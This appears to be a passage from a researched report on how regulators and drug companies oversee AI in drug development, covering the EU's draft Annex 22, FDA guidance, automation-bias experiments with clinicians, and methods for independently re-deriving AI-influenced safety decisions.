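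The draft requires manufacturers to keep test data separate from training data, because a model trained on the test images may have memorized the answers. The manufacturer must either collect the test data after training or set them aside before it starts. The developers should have no access to these data, and the system should log everyone who does. If a company has too few staff to keep its developers away from the test data, someone who may have seen them can work on training only with a colleague who hasn't.

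The manufacturer sets the pass mark before the test, and it must be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that most organisations have never measured their human error rate. Drapeau is a consultant to drug manufacturers on AI, so he would benefit if they had to do more measuring. But a company can't show, for example, that a camera matches its inspectors at finding cracked vials unless it knows how many the inspectors miss.

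Where it makes sense, the system should also record a confidence score for each of the model's answers and use a threshold. For example, the manufacturer might accept the model's verdict only when the score is above 0.95. If a vial gets a score of 0.60, the system marks the vial "undecided" and an inspector looks at it. Raising the threshold sends more vials to inspectors but lets fewer of the model's mistakes through. The threshold works only if the scores are realistic, meaning that about 95% of the verdicts with a score of 0.95 are right.

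### What the draft requires of the person in the loop

If a manufacturer tests a model less thoroughly because a person will make the final decision, PIC/S and the EMA's inspectors would require it to write down the operator's responsibilities, monitor her training and performance as in any other manual process, and keep records of her reviews. Depending on how critical the process is and how well the manufacturer tested the model, the operator may have to review or test every output.

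Drapeau describes this as an inverse relationship, in which weaker evidence about the model requires stronger evidence about the operator. This is probably the most useful idea in the draft, but the inspectors don't explain what counts as good performance by the operator. A company might record that an operator reviewed 4,000 outputs and signed every form on time, which shows that she was diligent but not that she can recognise a wrong output.

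The clauses also apply only where the company has reduced its testing of the model. If the company tested the model fully but still relies on an operator to catch the remaining errors, the draft, read literally, doesn't require it to monitor how well the operator catches them.

### The dispute over generative AI

Generative AI, which includes the language models behind AutoIND and Elsa, usually doesn't give the same answer twice. The draft therefore excludes it from critical uses and explicitly names large language models. This exclusion apparently covers even a language model that a manufacturer has set up to repeat its answers exactly. For other uses, the draft permits generative AI if qualified staff take responsibility for making sure its outputs are suitable.

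The consultation produced about 1,300 comments, according to the EMA (2026) notes of a February meeting. At that meeting, industry associations asked for a more flexible approach that could allow generative AI even in critical manufacturing if a company had a robust way of managing the risk.

One argument for allowing generative AI is that drug makers already control many variable processes. Some laboratory tests use living cells and never give exactly the same result twice, and two experienced employees may judge the same record differently. Manufacturers manage this variation by setting limits, training people and monitoring results. Drapeau suggests doing the same with generative AI by testing a particular person with a particular version of a system on one defined task. The company has to test the combination again if the supplier updates the model or the company changes the task.

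He also explains why the other rules in Annex 22 would be hard to apply to a language model:

- The manufacturer usually can't inspect the training data, so it can't prove that the test cases weren't among them.
- When a model explains its answer, it produces more text, which may not describe how it actually arrived at the answer.
- A model can give a high probability to a sentence that is false, so a confidence threshold may not catch it.
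- The supplier may change the model without the manufacturer noticing.

These are good reasons for caution, and training the operator doesn't remove any of them. The exclusion also has a weakness, because it depends on which uses a company classifies as critical. A company could ask a language model to write a specification and call this drafting, even though the specification determines which batches pass. If inspectors accepted that label, the model would fall under the lightest rules in the draft.

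On 30 June and 1 July 2026, the EMA held a workshop on AI guardrails and human oversight. Experts presented evidence on the first day, and the drafting group discussed it in private on the second. According to the event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, the agency wanted to know whether guardrails, meaning technical or procedural controls on what a model can do, could reliably prevent or contain invented data and wrong recommendations. It also asked how much human oversight a company would still need, whether that oversight would be sufficient, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

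The agency hasn't announced a change of position. In February it expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026, but the EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting give a date of early 2027. The exclusion remains in the only published text, which is still a draft.

### Who answers for the decision

Using AI doesn't change who is legally responsible, which in a clinical trial is the sponsor. ICH E6(R3), the current international standard for running trials, allows a sponsor to transfer tasks to a contractor, but the sponsor keeps ultimate responsibility. The FDA similarly says that sponsors remain responsible for side-effect reports "regardless of the technology utilized".

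In a US factory, the quality unit is responsible under 21 CFR 211.22, the rule that the FDA applied to Purolea's AI-written documents. In the EU, Directive 2001/83/EC requires a Qualified Person, an individual with legally defined training and experience, to certify each batch before it goes on sale. The EU has just adopted a new medicines law, but most of it will apply only 24 months after it enters into force, and the directive remains in effect until then, according to Arthur Cox's *EU Pharma Package* (2026).

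A software supplier can promise to compensate a manufacturer for losses, but it can't take over these duties. Manufacturers therefore have a good reason to check AI outputs, but Purolea's case shows that legal responsibility doesn't guarantee they will check them properly.

### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI, and its strictest duties are for "high-risk" systems. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for systems with listed purposes, such as biometrics, education and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) explains that the EU postponed both dates and plans to limit the Act's overlap with EU rules on medical devices.

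Most uses in drug development don't fit either category. A model that ranks molecules, sorts side-effect reports or measures vials is normally neither on the list nor part of a medical device. The Act also exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research and development. The model for Drug A is harder to classify, because software that decides which patients need hospital monitoring might count as a medical device.

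A duty that applies more widely requires organisations that use AI to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it. Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light* advises companies to document their training but notes that they don't have to certify any individual's competence.

### The device centre's approach

In August 2026 the FDA's device centre published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is a request for ideas, not draft or final guidance. It doesn't apply to drug development, but it offers another way to grade risk.

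The centre grades a software function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultancy's summary, lists the levels of independence as information that doesn't direct anyone, information that directs an action, action under supervision, and fully autonomous action. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that a score for future heart disease risk is less directive than an instruction to seek emergency care.

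This differs from the drug guidance, in which the FDA considers how much other evidence people have. Suppose the Drug A model only gave a nurse a risk score, and she decided who went home. The device centre would rate the model as having little independence. But if the nurse had no other information about the risk, the model's influence on her decision would still be high. The drug guidance identifies this problem better, while the device centre's scale would better show what changes when someone connects the score to the discharge system, so that low-risk participants go home without anyone deciding.

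The device centre also considers who checks the output. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that functions for patients may need stricter controls than those for clinicians, because lay people are less able to recognise an error. In the drug guidance, the FDA mentions the ability to detect harm only in a footnote, as part of certain other risk methods.

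The centre is considering a way to allow generative AI, which Annex 22 rules out for critical manufacturing. Generative models have too many possible inputs and outputs to test in the usual way, so the centre might assess a model's competence somewhat as hospitals assess clinicians, first on standard tasks and then under realistic conditions. It might also accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, including clinicians' reviews of sample outputs, according to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026).

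### Whether companies can show that oversight works

The main criticism of all these documents is that regulators demand human oversight but seldom explain how a company can show that it works. This is slightly unfair, since the FDA recommends testing the human-AI team, the joint principles cover human-AI interaction, and Annex 22 would have companies monitor their operators. But none of the documents specifies which errors a reviewer should be able to catch, how many of them, or under what time pressure. The FDA's two examples don't help, because no person reviews the AI's output in either one and both end at step 3, before the testing begins.

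At the February meeting, industry associations asked for templates, checklists and examples of evidence. The regulators replied that very detailed rules may not be feasible because many questions depend on context. They added that sponsors and applicants are ultimately responsible. According to the EMA notes, the regulators also wanted to avoid an administrative burden that would hold back responsible innovation.

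The number of errors a reviewer can be allowed to miss depends on the harm they could do, so a single pass mark would be too strict for some tasks and too lax for others. Detailed rules also go out of date quickly, and a small company might spend more on paperwork than on checking. The law firm Arnold & Porter argues in *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026) that the existing manufacturing rules are flexible enough for AI.

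Regulators could require a measurement without setting the same pass mark for everyone. Drapeau proposes testing whether reviewers can detect specific faults, such as an invented reference or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure. If a reviewer catches 90% of planted errors, her chance of finding all 29 in a test is 0.9 to the power of 29, or about 5%. Finding all 29 is therefore fairly strong evidence that she catches more than 90% of errors of that kind. To support a claim of 95%, she would have to find 59 out of 59.

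People who know that someone has planted errors look harder than they normally would, and the planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. This kind of test would still provide more information than a signature does, and the company could choose the pass mark to suit the decision.

The EMA could next address this in its planned guidance on AI in safety monitoring. In early results from a survey, regulators and companies considered human oversight the most critical topic for the guidance. The agency expects to publish a draft for comment in spring 2027, written as questions and answers so that it can add new ones as cases arise (EMA (2026) notes of a June meeting with industry).

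## How well do people catch errors when they review AI output?

Regulators expect people to catch the AI errors that testing misses. In experiments, people catch some AI errors, but they often do worse after seeing wrong AI advice than they would have alone. Most of this evidence comes from doctors diagnosing patients, because hardly anyone has run such experiments on drug development staff.

### The two forms of automation bias

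Automation bias can lead to commission errors, where a person acts on a wrong suggestion, and omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. Both terms come from a definition by Mosier and colleagues, quoted in full in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software.

In the liver failure case, a physician makes the first kind of error if she signs off on the model's suggestion of "not related to the drug" even though the hospital notes point to the drug. She makes the second kind if the model lists only five of the six urgent reports and she never opens the sixth.

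Researchers have observed people both following wrong computer advice and missing problems the computer failed to flag. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) summarises a study in which prescribing errors rose by 56.9% when a support system wrongly indicated that a drug was unsuitable for the patient. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, a legal paper, describes a study in which doctors read mammograms with computer prompts. When the computer failed to mark an abnormality, a significant number of the doctors failed to act on it. Some took the absence of a mark as reassurance when an image was ambiguous.

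Omissions are common when AI works on documents. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping* used OpenAI's o3-mini, now an old model, to extract data from scientific papers. Of the model's 164 errors, 83 were omissions of information in the source, and only 14 were inventions. A reviewer who checked only the statements the model made would have missed at least half the errors.

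### Why rare errors are easy to miss

A reviewer can't check everything, so she checks what seems doubtful. If errors are rare, most of what she checks turns out to be correct.

For example, a reviewer might doubt 80% of wrong claims and 5% of correct ones, and look up each claim she doubts. In a document with 500 claims, of which 100 are wrong, she doubts 80 wrong claims and 20 correct ones, so four out of five searches turn up an error. If only five of the 500 claims are wrong, she doubts four of them and about 25 correct ones, so only about one search in seven turns up an error. After a few such documents, she will probably start to skip some of the searches.

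A more accurate AI system can make its reviewer less careful. The finished document may still have fewer errors, though nobody expects the ones that remain. For example, a reviewer who catches 80 of 100 errors leaves 20, while one who catches only two of five leaves three.

Experiments seldom reproduce these conditions because researchers would need thousands of cases to collect enough errors. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), a study of how high cancer prevalence and AI affect radiologists, included as many examinations with cancer as without. In the experiments with planted errors below, 30% to 50% of the AI's suggestions were wrong. Reviewers in drug development will usually face much lower error rates, so they may catch a smaller share of the errors than participants in these experiments did.

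### Radiologists who received wrong suggestions

In the best-known experiment, published in 2023 as *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating supposedly made by an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

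| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases with a wrong suggestion.

These figures probably overstate the effect in ordinary practice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the AI system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI. Every reading also came with a suggestion, so there is no record of how the same radiologists would have rated the images without one. Some of the gap may come from correct suggestions improving their ratings.

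In a later study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in brain scans, with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as normal in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Moderately experienced readers did so in 14 readings, compared with 18 without AI, and very experienced readers did so in 19 both times.

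That result is more encouraging for experts than the mammogram study's, though it comes from only a handful of people. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a larger simulation with 223 health professionals, which also measured their accuracy without AI. Compared with that baseline, correct AI support made them much more accurate, and wrong support made them less accurate. The same review notes that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. They may therefore defer more when they review long documents.

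### When a person and an AI do better together

A company that adds a reviewer to an AI system usually assumes that the two will do better together than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this assumption in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, using 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

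The researchers combined tests with different scales by measuring differences in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). People with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but slightly worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.23).

A company can therefore get opposite impressions of the same system. The AI looks like a success when the company compares staff who use it with staff who don't, but the staff who use it may appear to make things worse when the company compares them with the AI alone. A company may still have reason to keep a reviewer who doesn't improve average accuracy, because the law may require one or because she may prevent a rare disaster that barely affects the average.

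Whether people added anything depended on how good they were at the task themselves. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, an AI system was right 73% of the time on two quite different tasks:

- For fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, and people with the AI 69%.
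- For pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI 90%.

The likely explanation is that people who know a subject can tell when to overrule the AI. This is one reason to worry about staff losing their skills as they rely on AI more.

The type of task also mattered. The combination of people and AI lost accuracy when people chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27) and seemed to gain when they created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). The gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. This fits the idea that AI is safer as a drafting tool than as decision support, although a text can score well for quality and still contain a serious error.

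Few of these experiments could have used anything like today's language models, but the pattern has partly held since then. In a trial with 70 US physicians, reported in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), physicians scored 75% on diagnostic cases with conventional resources and 82% to 85% with a customised GPT-4. The AI alone scored 87% or 90% (the paper gives both figures), which was not significantly different from the scores of the physicians who used it.

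### Doctors who received faulty chatbot advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the AI's output, which Everett and colleagues did not do. They described the plan for their trial in *Trust or Verify?* and reported the trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

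Physicians with sound recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set.

The 14-point loss is an average over all six cases, only three of which had errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the physicians lost an average of about 28 points on the flawed cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among those who read its advice.

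Everyone in the trial had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial doesn't show whether training helps, only that 20 hours isn't enough. It also compared bad AI advice with good AI advice, so it doesn't show how the physicians would have done without AI.

Evidence from real clinics is less alarming. In a trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), researchers looked for signs that physicians were adopting a chatbot's assessments by trying to tell from the clinical notes which physicians had received its help. They did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in history-taking, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment plans.

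This suggests that physicians don't simply copy what a chatbot gives them. But notes could also look alike because the chatbot and the physicians mostly agreed, and agreement is harmless when the chatbot is right. Researchers can measure how often physicians accept wrong advice only if they know which advice was wrong.

### Can anyone review 90 pages?

In a BioCentury commentary, Craig Rayner, who sells AI decision tools, says he thinks drug companies rely too much on final review. He argues that companies should build checks into the work from the start, because nobody can properly check 90 pages as fast as AI writes them. In his view, they should divide the work into pieces small enough for a person to concentrate on, and record who wrote each section, how much of it came from AI and which source supports each claim.

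He supports the argument with a study in which expert reviewers knew that some abstracts were fabricated and still missed about a third of the fabricated ones. He doesn't name it, but the description matches Gao, Howard and colleagues (2023), *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts*. They took 50 medical papers from five leading journals and had ChatGPT write a new abstract for each from the title. Four reviewers read 25 abstracts each and guessed which were real. The reviewers missed 16 of the 50 generated abstracts (32%) and mistook 7 of the 50 real ones for fakes.

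The study is weaker evidence than Rayner's summary suggests. The four reviewers were members of the study team, and they judged who had written an abstract, not whether its claims were true. They had no data to check the claims against, whereas a reviewer at a drug company should have the study reports. Rayner attributes the misses to automation bias, but the reviewers had no machine's answer to defer to and found the texts hard to tell apart.

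People don't seem to have become much better at recognising AI text since then. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* includes a later experiment in which participants correctly identified the source of 73% of the messages to patients written by GPT-3.5, but only 50% of those written by doctors.

Simple arithmetic supports Rayner's main point independently of the study. A 90-page document with 400 words per page has 36,000 words. Reading it at 250 words per minute takes 144 minutes, not including time spent checking sources.

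If a document makes 500 factual claims and 1% are wrong, it contains five errors. A reviewer with a 60% chance of catching each error will, on average, find three and miss two. Her chance of finding all five is 0.6 to the power of 5, or about 8%.

She could instead look up every claim. At two minutes each, that would take almost 17 hours. If she caught 95% of the errors this way, her chance of finding all five would rise to about 77%. She would still have to look separately for anything the document left out.

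A person can review 90 pages properly in about two working days. The Takeda writers estimated that AutoIND saved over 95 hours on each first draft, so a company could spend 17 hours on checking and still save over 78 hours. A company with less time could have the reviewer look up only the 50 claims that matter most for the dose, which would take 100 minutes.

### Evidence from drug development itself

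Published experiments that give safety assessors, regulatory writers or quality reviewers deliberately wrong AI output are hard to find and may not exist. CIOMS's *Draft report for Public Consultation* (2025) already lists assessing whether a drug caused a reaction among its example uses of AI. *AI for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) is the plan for a survey, still in progress, of the research on this use.

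The available material is mostly warnings from people in the industry. Companies must quickly report reactions that are both serious and unexpected. Ahmad (2026) warns in *When AI Says "Expected"*, a blog post for the consultancy QbD Group, that a company may miss such a report if an AI system labels the reaction "expected" and the assessor accepts the label. This is plausible, but it's an opinion published by a consultancy that works in this field.

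In drug development, the AIM-NASH validation study comes closest to an experiment on how well people catch AI errors. But the pathologists had to accept any AI score within one point of their own, so the study gives little evidence of how many errors they noticed.

There is more evidence on medical documents, and some of it is favourable to review. According to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, human review reduced significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Editing took about four and a half minutes per note, and omissions were harder to spot than other errors. But dictated notes are easier to check than a summary of 60 animal studies, because the reviewer can often just compare the note with what someone said.

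*Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing* (2026) lists types of error that would matter more in a trial application, including citations attached to the wrong claim, misleading descriptions of risk and the omission of clinically critical patient groups. For example, every sentence in a safety summary could be accurate even though the summary omits the drug's danger to people with kidney disease.

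The findings from medicine probably carry over best to safety assessment. Deciding from a case report whether a drug caused liver failure is much like diagnosing a written case, and the physicians who do it have the same kind of training. There is no obvious reason why working for a drug company would make them less likely to be misled by a wrong AI suggestion.

The findings apply less well to long documents and batch records, which several people usually check, sometimes over days instead of minutes. But a second reviewer who knows that a first has signed may read less carefully, and nobody seems to have measured how many AI errors get past several reviewers. Participants in experiments also know that their mistakes won't harm a patient, which could make them less careful than they are at work, though knowing that researchers are watching could make them more careful. Reviewers in drug development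 probably make the same kind of error, but a company shouldn't use the percentages from the experiments in its risk assessment as if they were its own.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

One way to guard against a misleading AI suggestion is to form a view before seeing it. Agudo and colleagues tested this in a simulated court, where 150 members of the public in Spain read witness statements and judged whether each of three defendants was guilty. A supposed AI system gave the right assessment for the first two defendants and the wrong one for the third. People who saw the wrong assessment before giving their own judgement were less accurate than those who judged first.

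This is partly true by design, since advice that people haven't seen can't mislead them. It's harder to get people to keep a correct judgement once they've seen the advice. Agudo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on choosing healthier meals, in which people who answered first were more accurate and less compliant when the AI was wrong, but still showed some bias. Rayner also mentions studies in which people abandoned correct answers because a machine disagreed.

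Everett and colleagues tested whether physicians do better when they answer before seeing the AI's opinion, and found no overall benefit. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI was better than most of the physicians in the trial, so they had few errors to catch and much to gain from following it. Answering first is more useful for protecting against an AI's mistakes than for raising average scores.

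Physicians who answered first also took 57 seconds longer per case. This difference was not statistically significant, but it rose to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded participants who hadn't followed the instructions. If each urgent safety report also took 92 seconds longer, a company with 5,000 of them a year would need about 128 more hours of physicians' work, which is modest given that these reports may involve a death.

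The researchers had told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but in the transcripts its analysis showed signs of being influenced by that answer. A company that wants two separate opinions should therefore not give the model the physician's answer until the model has finished its own analysis.

### Showing uncertainty and giving feedback

In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch suggested showing readers the probability of each AI output, teaching them how the system reaches its results, and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues looked at experiments that displayed the AI's confidence or explained its answers, and found that neither made a significant difference on average.

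A more recent trial used a stronger signal and had better results. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians trained in using AI assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average from three language models of different families. The physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

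It's unclear which part of the display helped. The traffic light probably helped most, because it showed the physicians which recommendations to check, while a general accuracy figure applies equally to right and wrong recommendations. But the light is also AI output, so if all the models miss the same error, the wrong recommendation gets a green light and the physician has even less reason to check it. Errors that researchers insert on purpose may also be easier for other models to detect than errors that a model makes naturally.

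Feedback may also affect how well people work with AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) reanalyses the 74 papers behind the Vaccaro results and finds that most of the experiments gave participants little opportunity to learn when to trust the AI. Combinations of people and AI did somewhat better when participants were told whether their answers were right. Explanations were associated with better results when participants also got this feedback, and with worse results when they didn't. These comparisons are between different experiments, so something other than feedback could explain the differences.

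In drug development, it is difficult to give reviewers feedback on their judgments. A radiologist may find out within weeks whether a suspicious spot was cancer, but a trial result can take years, and a rejected molecule usually doesn't reach a trial. Old cases with known outcomes could provide some of the missing feedback. For example, a safety department could have new assessors work through past reports with AI suggestions and tell them after each one what a panel of experts had concluded.

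### Smaller units and planted errors

Rayner's proposal to divide documents into smaller pieces is reasonable, but no trial seems to have tested it. Dividing 90 pages into ten sections lets ten people read for about a quarter of an hour each, or one person take breaks, though the total reading time is still 144 minutes. It also makes clear who is responsible for which claims. The risk is that nobody notices when one section contradicts another. If section 3 gives the highest safe dose as 5 mg and section 7 gives it as 50 mg, each reviewer could find her own section convincing. Someone still has to read the whole document to check that it is consistent and that nothing is missing.

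Drapeau proposed planting errors to test reviewers, but this might also improve their everyday checking. If a company changes 20 correct claims in the 500-claim document into wrong ones, there are 25 errors to find instead of five. The reviewer who doubts 80% of wrong claims and 5% of correct ones would then find an error in almost half of her searches, up from one in seven, which gives her more reason to keep looking. There seems to be no published trial of this with AI output either, so the benefit is a prediction.

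Planted errors would also help a company interpret how much its reviewers edit. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* warns that light editing may mean either that the AI was accurate or that nobody looked closely. Heavy editing doesn't prove that the review was good either. In a study the paper cites, people extracting hospital data were wrong in nearly half of their disagreements with an AI system. With planted errors, the company knows the right answers in advance and can count how many of the errors its reviewers find.

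With this method, reviewers spend time on errors that didn't need to exist, and a planted error could be left in the document by mistake. A wrong dose planted as a test is just as dangerous to a volunteer as an accidental one, so someone has to keep a list of every planted error and restore the original text before the document leaves the company.

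## What does it take to re-derive a decision that AI influenced?

A reviewer who finds every planted error in an AI summary has still checked only the summary. Re-deriving the decision from the source evidence takes much longer, so a company needs to know what it gains from the extra time.

### An error that each check misses

Suppose an AI system summarises the file of a woman in a drug trial whose blood tests show liver injury. According to the summary, an ultrasound showed gallstones, the gallstones caused the injury, and the study drug did not contribute.

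A physician who reviews the summary will probably approve it even if nobody ever scanned the patient, because gallstones can disturb liver tests.

Reproducing the output wouldn't help either. If the system mistook a scan request for a scan result, it will probably make the same mistake when rerun on the same file.

The AI's explanation can look like evidence. It might list the patient's abdominal pain, her raised bilirubin (a yellow pigment that the liver normally clears) and the gallstones on the scan. The pain and the raised bilirubin are real, and the reasoning holds if the gallstones are too. But the explanation relies on the same misreading of the scan, and it may leave out test results that don't fit. A physician who checks only the reasoning will miss both problems.

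If she re-derived the decision, she would look for the scan and discover that there isn't one. She would still miss errors in the source evidence. For example, if the hospital laboratory mixed up two patients' blood samples, she would reach a wrong conclusion from a genuine laboratory report.

### Settling the question and the criteria first

The reviewer and the AI have to answer the same question. In US trials, the legal question is whether there is a "reasonable possibility" that the drug caused the harm. The eCFR's *IND safety reporting* defines this as evidence to suggest a causal relationship. Suppose a physician thinks there is a 70% chance that gallstones were the cause and a 30% chance that it was the drug. She would say "gallstones" if asked for the most likely cause, but she might well say yes if asked whether there is a reasonable possibility that it was the drug. If the AI answered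 one of these questions and she answered the other, their disagreement would mean very little.

The company should also write down its criteria before anyone opens the file. Otherwise, someone who already knows that a liver enzyme rose to five times its limit, and who wants to dismiss the case, can easily set the threshold at ten times.

Vague criteria also make a decision harder to re-derive. Older methods of judging whether a drug had harmed the liver ended in verdicts such as "compatible" or "suggestive". Nobody had accurately defined these words, so assessors interpreted them differently, according to *RUCAM in Drug and Herb Induced Liver Injury*. Experts responded by agreeing on RUCAM, a scoring method that assigns points to specific findings. This helped, but a Chinese clinical guideline that recommends RUCAM, *CSH guidelines for the diagnosis and treatment of drug-induced liver injury*,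 still criticises some of its scoring standards as vague.

### What the reviewer sees, and when

The reviewer needs the original records, including those the AI didn't cite. For a liver case, the FDA's *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009) lists what the sponsor should collect, including the dates when the patient started and stopped the drug, every liver test with its date and normal range, all other medicines, alcohol use, hepatitis tests and any scan results. The FDA still listed this guidance as final in February 2026.

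She also has to search for evidence that the AI left out, and she needs a list of possible causes that didn't come from the AI. The FDA's guidance names the common alternative causes of liver injury: viral hepatitis, alcohol, autoimmune disease, bile duct disease, poor blood supply to the liver and other drugs. She can check whether the file contains a test for each. Some evidence won't be in any file. The FDA warns that participants may not mention herbal products or nonprescription painkillers unless someone asks about them specifically.

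If she looks for missing documents with the search tool the AI used, she will probably miss the same ones. She would do better to ask the hospital for a list of every test it ordered and compare that with the file.

The reviewer should record her own answer and her reasons before she sees the AI's, because wrong advice can lead even experienced physicians away from the right answer. The US Drug-Induced Liver Injury Network, a research group that keeps a register of these injuries, applies the same principle to human opinions. Three liver specialists score each case separately and see one another's scores only after all three have finished (*Drug-Induced Liver Injury Network Causality Assessment*).

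A company could accidentally reveal the AI's answer to the physician who is re-deriving the decision. If its software displays that answer at the top of every case, somebody has to hide the field until she has saved her own conclusion. She will also know the answer before she opens the file if the company sends her only cases that the AI labelled "not related". Mixing in some cases that the AI labelled "related" would fix this.

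### Who does the work, and what she can change

The reviewer must be able to reach the conclusion without help from the AI. A general physician can compare a blood test result with its limit, but may not know which patterns suggest a blocked bile duct. The FDA advises investigators to consider consulting a liver specialist.

She also needs enough time to read the records herself. The specialists in the US network have two to three weeks for each case, which is fine for research but far too slow for an urgent safety report. In urgent cases, one physician can re-derive the case quickly, and the sponsor can report it if necessary and send it to a panel afterwards.

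The company has to decide in advance what happens if she and the AI disagree. In the US network, the three specialists first try to settle their differences by email over four days. If they can't, they present the case to the network's other liver specialists in a conference call. If the three still disagree, a majority vote decides, with one vote per centre. A European register uses at least three clinicians from outside the hospital that enrolled the patient. They calculate a RUCAM score, but their own judgement prevails if the two conflict (*A new framework for advancing in drug‐induced liver injury research*). They can also leave a case open and ask for more information, which is often sensible when a scan is missing.

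Finally, she needs the authority to overturn the AI's answer. If she can only add a comment to a case the system has already closed, the AI's answer stands. Her conclusion should take effect unless someone responsible for the decision overrules her and writes down why. She also has to reach it before people act on the AI's answer. For example, reversing the answer after the next group of volunteers has received the drug can't undo their exposure.

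### Two programmers, one table

Drug developers already use several checks that meet some of these conditions, and most are older than the current AI systems.

For important results, sponsors often use double programming, in which two programmers each produce the same statistical table from the raw trial data and the same written specification. Neither uses the other's code, and they compare their outputs. Gupta and Sabat Stofsel (2025), one of whom heads a software company in this field, explain that the purpose is independence, not duplicated effort. When the outputs differ, it is usually because one programmer forgot a condition or detail in the specification, according to a guest column in Clinical Leader (2025).

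Double programming doesn't catch errors in the specification. If the specification wrongly defines people who left the trial as treatment successes, both programmers will count them that way, and their outputs will match.

Suppose each programmer gets 5% of tables wrong, and 1% of tables have a wrong specification. If the programmers work independently, both will get the same table wrong 0.25% of the time, and even then their outputs will match only if they made the same mistake. Comparing the outputs won't catch any of the wrong specifications. At least four-fifths of the undetected errors therefore come from the specification, and a third programmer would make little difference. Comparing the specification with the trial protocol would help much more.

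Programmers who ask the same language model to write their code may also share its mistakes, so they are less independent than they look.

Gupta and Sabat Stofsel point out that the FDA doesn't require sponsors to double-program everything. In *Determining a risk-proportionate approach to the validation of statistical programming* (2023), Gamble, Lewis and colleagues found no guidance on validating the programs that trial statisticians write, and set out to develop an approach that bases the amount of checking on the risk.

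### Scans, patient data and factory calculations

In many cancer trials, hospitals send scans to a central facility, where two radiologists measure the tumours separately. They don't know which treatment the patient received or what the hospital's doctor concluded. If they disagree on whether the cancer has grown, a third radiologist usually decides. This catches mistakes by one radiologist, and it removes the bias of a doctor who knows the patient is on the new drug and hopes it works.

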